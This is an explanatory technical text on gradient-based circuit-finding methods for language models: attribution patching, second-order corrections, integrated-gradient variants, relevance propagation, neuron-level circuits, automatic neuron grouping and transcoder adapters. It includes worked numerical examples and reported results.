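The edges of an attribution graph are exact for the local replacement model, but researchers test them by intervening on the original model, which has too many units to test one by one. On a 1,024-token prompt, the neurons of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 70B have 2.7 billion activations (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*), and patching each one would take a separate run. Researchers therefore still use gradients to estimate which interventions would matter. These estimates are approximate, but they apply to the original model and need no transcoder. They have also improved enough that some researchers now trace circuits through ordinary neurons.

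### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed for language models, uses the gradient to estimate what would happen if activation patching replaced a unit's activation with its value on another prompt. If $n(x)$ is the unit's activation on the original prompt and $n(x^{\mathrm{patch}})$ its activation on the other prompt, the estimated change in output is

$$\hat I(n) = \big(n(x^{\mathrm{patch}}) - n(x)\big)\cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial n}\bigg|_{x} .$$

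This is gradient times activation, except that the gradient is multiplied by the change in activation between the two prompts, so the second prompt supplies the baseline. One run on each prompt and one backward pass give an estimate for every unit in the model.

Kramár and colleagues rank the units by the size of these estimates, then run activation patching on the top-ranked units. An estimate that is too high wastes one run, but one that is wrongly close to zero does more harm because nobody then tests the unit. They found two common causes of these false negatives.

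One cause is saturation, which is especially common in attention. For example, if a head divides its attention between two positions with scores of 6 and 0, the first position gets a share of 0.9975. If patching the first position's key lowers its score to −2, its share falls to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. But the softmax is almost flat at a score of 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a drop of only $8 \times 0.0025 = 0.02$. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly with the patched key or query and using the gradient only for what comes after it. Doing this for all the keys and queries takes less compute than two extra runs of the model.

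The other cause is cancellation. If a unit adds 10 to the output directly and subtracts 9 through later layers, patching it changes the output by 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is almost 0. To catch such units, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, block the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. The averages don't show whether a unit raises or lowers the output, but filtering doesn't require the sign.

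Plain attribution patching found the important units in fewer runs than any other method the researchers tested, and the two changes improved it further. The researchers also patched random groups of low-scoring units to estimate how large the remaining misses could be.

### Adding the second derivative

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate with the next term of the Taylor series. If patching changes the activation $a$ by $\delta$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to $a$, then

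$$F(a + \delta) - F(a) \approx \nabla F \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta .$$

Computing the new term takes one more backward pass. When the ratio of its size to that of the first term is near 1, the error could be as large as the estimate. Zhang and Wang suggest scoring every unit with plain attribution patching and correcting only those with a high ratio.

They expected the curvature of a neuron's own activation function to help little, because most of the error comes from the layers after it. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. This doesn't contradict the softmax fix, which applies to keys and queries that feed straight into a strongly nonlinear step.

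For large changes in activation, Zhang and Wang divide $\delta$ into several steps and recompute both terms at each step. On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

The theory assumes that the output is a smooth function of the activation, and the correction can fail when it isn't, as in the saturated network $F = \min(h_1 + h_2,\ 2)$. At $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 1$, the first and second derivatives are both zero. Zhang and Wang's procedure would flag $h_1$, because it treats a zero estimate as unreliable, but the one-step correction would still predict no change from setting $h_1$ to zero, when the true drop is 1. Evaluating the gradient along the way, as Integrated Gradients does, helps here. With five steps, the gradient is 1 on the last two, and the estimated drop is 0.8.

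### Path integrals between two prompts

Researchers had already brought back path integrals to fix saturation. Hanna and colleagues did so in 2024 with EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with Integrated Gradients), which scores the connections between a model's components. Marks and colleagues used path integrals to find sparse feature circuits, small sets of sparse autoencoder features that together produce a behaviour. Both methods usually take their baseline from a contrasting prompt, such as one with a plural subject instead of a singular one. Conductance was first used with a black image or an empty text as the baseline.

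The methods also follow different paths, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows by comparing their formulas. Conductance and EAP-IG both move the input, but conductance weights the gradient at each step by the unit's change, while EAP-IG uses the average gradient. The version from Marks and colleagues keeps the input fixed and moves the activations in a straight line.

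The curved-path network from the Captum section shows how much this matters. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(4x - 2)$ goes from 0 to 2, $h_2 = x$ goes from 0 to 1, and the output is again capped at 2.

| Score | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conductance | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| EAP-IG formula | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Straight line, both units together | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
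| Straight line, one unit at a time | 1 | 0 | 1 |

EAP-IG gives $h_1$ too high a score because the gradient averages 0.8 over the whole path but only 0.6 over the second half, when $h_1$ is growing. The last row follows the formula in Arora and colleagues literally, moving only one unit, and gives the ablation effect again. In practice, ten backward passes are enough for their scores, so the software must be moving many units at once.

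Arora and colleagues call conductance "arguably the most principled" way to apply Integrated Gradients to hidden units and regret that recent benchmarks omit it, but their own experiments use the straight line through the activations. When Wu and colleagues added conductance to EAP-IG, results on real models improved only modestly, so the widespread use of simpler formulas may not have made results much worse.

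### Relevance propagation

Relevance propagation also deals with unreliable gradients, but needs only one backward pass. The model runs forward as usual. On the way back, each nonlinear step gets a rule that treats it as linear around the current input. The method dates from 2015, when its authors used it to explain which parts of an input mattered. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, use it for hidden units, with these rules for transformers:

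| Step | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalization | Hold the scale fixed |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights fixed |
| Activation function | Write it as the input times a factor, and hold the factor fixed |
| Product of two values | Halve the gradient to each value |

The first two rules are the same as in an attribution graph. The third applies to functions such as SiLU, which many language models use in their MLPs. SiLU is defined as $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At $z = 2$, the output is 1.76. The ordinary gradient there is 1.09, so gradient times input gives 2.18. Holding $\sigma(2) = 0.88$ fixed instead gives $2 \times 0.88 = 1.76$, which equals the output.

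The fourth rule is for gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two values. If the values are 3 and 2, the output is 6, but gradient times activation credits each value with 6, a total of 12. Halving the gradient credits each value with 3, for a total of 6.

RelP multiplies the change in a unit's activation between two prompts by the coefficient from this backward pass, so it takes no more compute than attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both methods on 100 pairs of prompts from the indirect-object task, where swapping two names changes the right answer. They left out the attention rule and measured how well each method's scores correlated with the results of activation patching. The table gives some of the correlations, rounded to two decimals, with attribution patching before the arrow and RelP after it.

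| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 |

RelP was nearly perfect for the MLPs of GPT-2 large, where attribution patching was useless. Nanda had already warned that attribution patching's linear estimate breaks down at the first MLP of GPT-2 small and in the residual stream, where activations are large and normalization is nonlinear. RelP's advantage is smaller for attention outputs, and even its scores are only roughly accurate on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. These comparisons all use a single task with templated prompts.

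The reason RelP works so well is less clear. Arora and colleagues, who developed the same method independently, prove that its scores satisfy completeness, but their proof multiplies the coefficient by the whole activation, which means a baseline of zero, and omits bias terms. When the baseline is a contrasting prompt, the scores need not add up to the change in output. If $z$ was 1 on the other prompt, SiLU changes by 1.03 between the two. RelP gives 0.88, while the ordinary gradient gives 1.09, which is closer. RelP's advantage must therefore come from how errors build up over many layers, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues attribute it to noisy gradients in deep networks.

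RelP doesn't solve the saturation problem either. In the two-unit network, the output is $2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - h_1 - h_2)$, and the ReLU is off. Its fixed factor is 0, so both units again get a score of 0.

### Two hundred neurons for subject and verb

RelP makes the whole model linear around one prompt, as transcoders do, but keeps the model's own neurons. Arora and colleagues used it to ask whether circuits need learned features. Their main test is subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should give "have" a higher logit than "has".

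They score a neuron by

$$\big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are two prompts that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, $m$ is the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, and the derivative comes from the linearized backward pass. They average the scores over 300 pairs of prompts and keep the $k$ neurons with the highest averages. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two units.

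To test the circuit, they run the original model on 40 new pairs and set every unit outside the circuit to its mean. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that survives:

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})} .$$

If the full model prefers the right verb by 4, the circuit alone prefers it by 3.6, and setting everything to its mean leaves no preference, then faithfulness is 0.9. They also ablate the circuit and compute the same ratio for the rest of the model, which should be close to 0. (They call this second score completeness, but it has nothing to do with attributions adding up.)

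On Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of about 200 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect results on both scores, averaged over four kinds of sentence. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features had to be about as large to do as well. With Integrated Gradients, neurons did somewhat worse than features. RelP removed that difference and needed one backward pass instead of ten. Neurons also compared well with autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and when the researchers had no contrasting prompts and used a baseline of zero.

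The earlier results were very different. On Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found that about 100 autoencoder features accounted for most of the model's performance on the same task, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the experiment with RelP and got similar numbers.

Arora and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to what counts as a neuron. They say earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the second linear map has mixed the neurons together. No nonlinear function acts on these coordinates one by one, so there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. In their experiments, circuits built from MLP outputs were about 100 times larger than circuits built from the neurons' activations. The models differ too, so the definition of a neuron may not explain the whole gap.

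The scoring method seems to matter less for large units. On a benchmark for finding circuits of whole attention heads and MLPs in Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues report an average error of 0.08 for both RelP and plain attribution patching. The two versions with Integrated Gradients had errors of 0.10 and 0.16.

A circuit with few neurons can still have far too many connections to read. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, kept the strongest connections, and reached a faithfulness of over 80% with about 100,000 connections. The scores that worked best counted only the direct effect of one neuron on another, blocking the gradient through the MLPs in between.

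### Finding Texas without a transcoder

Arora and colleagues then repeated some of the best-known transcoder studies with neurons. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the sum of the top five logits. They left out 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit and at many positions, because these seemed to carry no information about the task.

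Of the 257 neurons found for the Dallas question, the researchers picked 23 whose automatic descriptions looked meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had used cross-layer transcoders to find the same groups in a different model. Multiplying a group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions.

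They also ran the model on 10,000 additions of numbers from 0 to 99. For each possible last digit of the sum, they found at least one neuron whose attribution score separated sums ending in that digit from the others almost perfectly. As a check, they looked for neurons that track the sum's remainder after dividing by numbers from 2 to 9. They found hardly any except for 2 and 5, which divide 10. Neurons for the tens digit were noisier and may track the approximate size of the sum instead.

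These results are good evidence that the main steps don't depend on transcoders, but weaker evidence that neurons are as easy to interpret. The researchers knew which groups and digits to look for, and they chose fewer than a tenth of the neurons for the Dallas diagram. The automatic descriptions often would not have led them to the neurons they chose. For example, one neuron very reliably marked sums ending in 7, but its description was about years such as 2017 in texts on American presidents. The researchers also didn't look for counterparts to the transcoders' "lookup table" features.

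### Do transcoders beat neurons?

Ameisen and colleagues had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They compared cross-layer transcoders, per-layer transcoders and "thresholded neurons", where every activation below a threshold is set to zero. They tried many thresholds because a higher one leaves neurons that are easier to interpret but loses more of the MLP's output. Both kinds of transcoder did much better than the neurons on every measure, including reconstruction error, number of active units, automatic interpretability scores and graph scores.

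The two experiments select neurons differently. An activation threshold keeps the most active neurons, regardless of their effect on the output. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 0.5 and adds 10 to a logit per unit of activation, while another has an activation of 5 and adds only 0.2 per unit. The first contributes 5 to the logit and the second contributes 1. A threshold of 1 would remove the first neuron and keep the second, while the gradient-based score would keep the first.

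The two groups also look for neurons that serve different purposes. Ameisen and colleagues want one set of units that reproduces the MLPs on any text, so they set the rest to zero on varied ordinary text. Arora and colleagues want the units that determine which of two verb forms the model chooses in sentences of a fixed pattern, and they set the rest to their means. The means preserve what the sentences have in common, so the 200 neurons only have to carry the difference between singular and plural. Those neurons could not run the model on ordinary text by themselves.

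The results are compatible because transcoders are better than thresholded neurons as a general description of an MLP, while well-chosen neurons are about as good as autoencoder features for reproducing one behaviour. A better test would compare cross-layer transcoders with neurons chosen by attribution on the same prompts, which neither experiment does. Arora and colleagues criticise this omission, which would be fairly easy to fix, since Ameisen and colleagues note that their method also works with MLP neurons and can still "produce useful insights".

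Even for general text, thresholding may understate how well neurons can preserve a model's predictions. With Shabalin and Piotrowski's linear correction, the most active neurons preserved predictions better than a transcoder did. That result is from a different model, but it suggests that some of the loss comes from setting the other neurons to zero without compensating for them.

Neurons have the advantage of computing the MLP's output exactly, so a neuron graph has no error nodes and no risk that a transcoder has memorized an answer the MLP computes in several steps. The approximation is instead in the edges, which describe each neuron's response correctly only near the given prompt.

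### Naming groups of neurons automatically

A circuit of 257 neurons is still too large for a person to read. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping and labelling that researchers had done by hand.

People usually label a unit from the texts on which it is most active and the tokens it directly promotes, both of which concern the token position where the unit is active. The ADAG researchers found that this misses a lot, because the eight preceding tokens explained most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. ADAG therefore gives each neuron a profile that uses gradients to measure how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron and how much the neuron contributed to each candidate next token.

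ADAG compares two neurons by taking the harmonic mean of two similarities, one for each part of their profiles, with negative similarities set to zero. The result is high only if both parts match. For example, two neurons that both respond to "Dallas" with a similarity of 0.9 get a combined similarity of 0 if one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it. When the researchers used k-means, a standard clustering method, to form 64 groups, 10.3% of the neuron pairs within a group had opposite effects on all the candidate tokens, compared with 0.0% for ADAG.

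Language models then write several descriptions of each group, and another model predicts the group's scores from each description. ADAG keeps the description that gives the best predictions. On eight groups from the capitals task, the average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.774 for ADAG's descriptions of what the neurons respond to and 0.779 for human labels. For descriptions of what the neurons promote, it was 0.812 for ADAG and 0.648 for human labels. ADAG has some advantage here because it keeps the best of several descriptions, but its labels are clearly usable. The researchers also used ADAG to find groups of neurons behind a jailbreak that gets harmful medical advice from the model, and could steer the model using those groups. A person still has to choose the number of groups.

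### Where learned features still help

Learned features can isolate something that has no neurons of its own, such as the effect of further training. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that had learned to write long chains of reasoning. The two models have the same number of neurons, and training changed the weights of all of them a little. At each layer, Hu and colleagues trained a transcoder $T$ to supply only the difference:

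$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\mathrm{before}}(x) + T(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{\mathrm{after}}(x).$$

The difference was much simpler than the MLP itself. These adapters averaged 0.1 to 10 active features per layer and token, while transcoders for whole MLPs typically have 20 to 200. Putting the old MLPs into the reasoning model made it choose a different top token 28.5% of the time. With adapters, this fell to between 9.2% and 13.6%, close to the 8.5% that Hu and colleagues got by fully retraining the MLPs. The adapters typically recovered 50% to 90% of the gain in accuracy on reasoning tests.

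To encourage faithfulness inside the model, Hu and colleagues trained the replacement with an added penalty. They passed activations from the reasoning model through the remaining layers of the replacement, and vice versa, and penalized differences in the final prediction. Without this penalty, the replacement's hidden states still closely matched the reasoning model's, but models that mixed layers from both made much worse predictions.

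A language model sorted the features and classed only about 8.6% as related to reasoning itself, about 37% as responding to technical content, and 48% as responding to ordinary language. The researchers used attribution graphs to trace words of hesitation such as "wait" to 2.4% of the features. Removing these features cut the length of the answers by more than half, without lowering accuracy on three of four tests. Suppressing the same features in the actual reasoning model also shortened its answers, with a slight loss of accuracy. The adapters can't show what training changed in the attention layers.

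The features' meanings were only slightly clearer than those of neurons. A language model wrote a description of each unit from the texts that activated it most, and then used the description to recognize other such texts. It was right 82% to 84% of the time for Hu and colleagues' features and 80% for neurons. With texts from the whole range of a feature's activity, accuracy fell to between 69% and 73%, but Hu and colleagues don't report that figure for neurons. Learned features had a much larger advantage for very specific concepts in Shabalin and Piotrowski's test with two-word phrases.

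Transcoder features also have connections that stay the same on every prompt, at least through the residual stream and apart from normalization. The neurons in gated MLPs don't. Such a neuron multiplies a gate value $g \cdot x$, after SiLU, by a second value $u \cdot x$, where $g$ and $u$ are fixed weight vectors. If an earlier neuron writes the vector $d$ to the stream, RelP gives the connection the weight

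$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(g \cdot x)\,\big[(u \cdot x)(g \cdot d) + (g \cdot x)(u \cdot d)\big],$$

which depends on $x$. With $g \cdot d = 1$ and $u \cdot d = 2$, the weight is 4.4 on a prompt where $g \cdot x = 4$ and $u \cdot x = 1$, but −1.5 on a prompt where $g \cdot x = 1$ and $u \cdot x = -6$. The same connection can therefore help on one prompt and hinder on another, and a researcher has to compute it again each time.

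Ameisen and colleagues used the fixed connections to study addition in general instead of one sum at a time. They examined the weights between features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 two-digit additions. Most of the connections made sense. Features for the numbers being added fed into lookup-table features, which fed into features for the sum. Restricting the analysis to these features avoided much of the interference that makes the same weights hard to read across all text.
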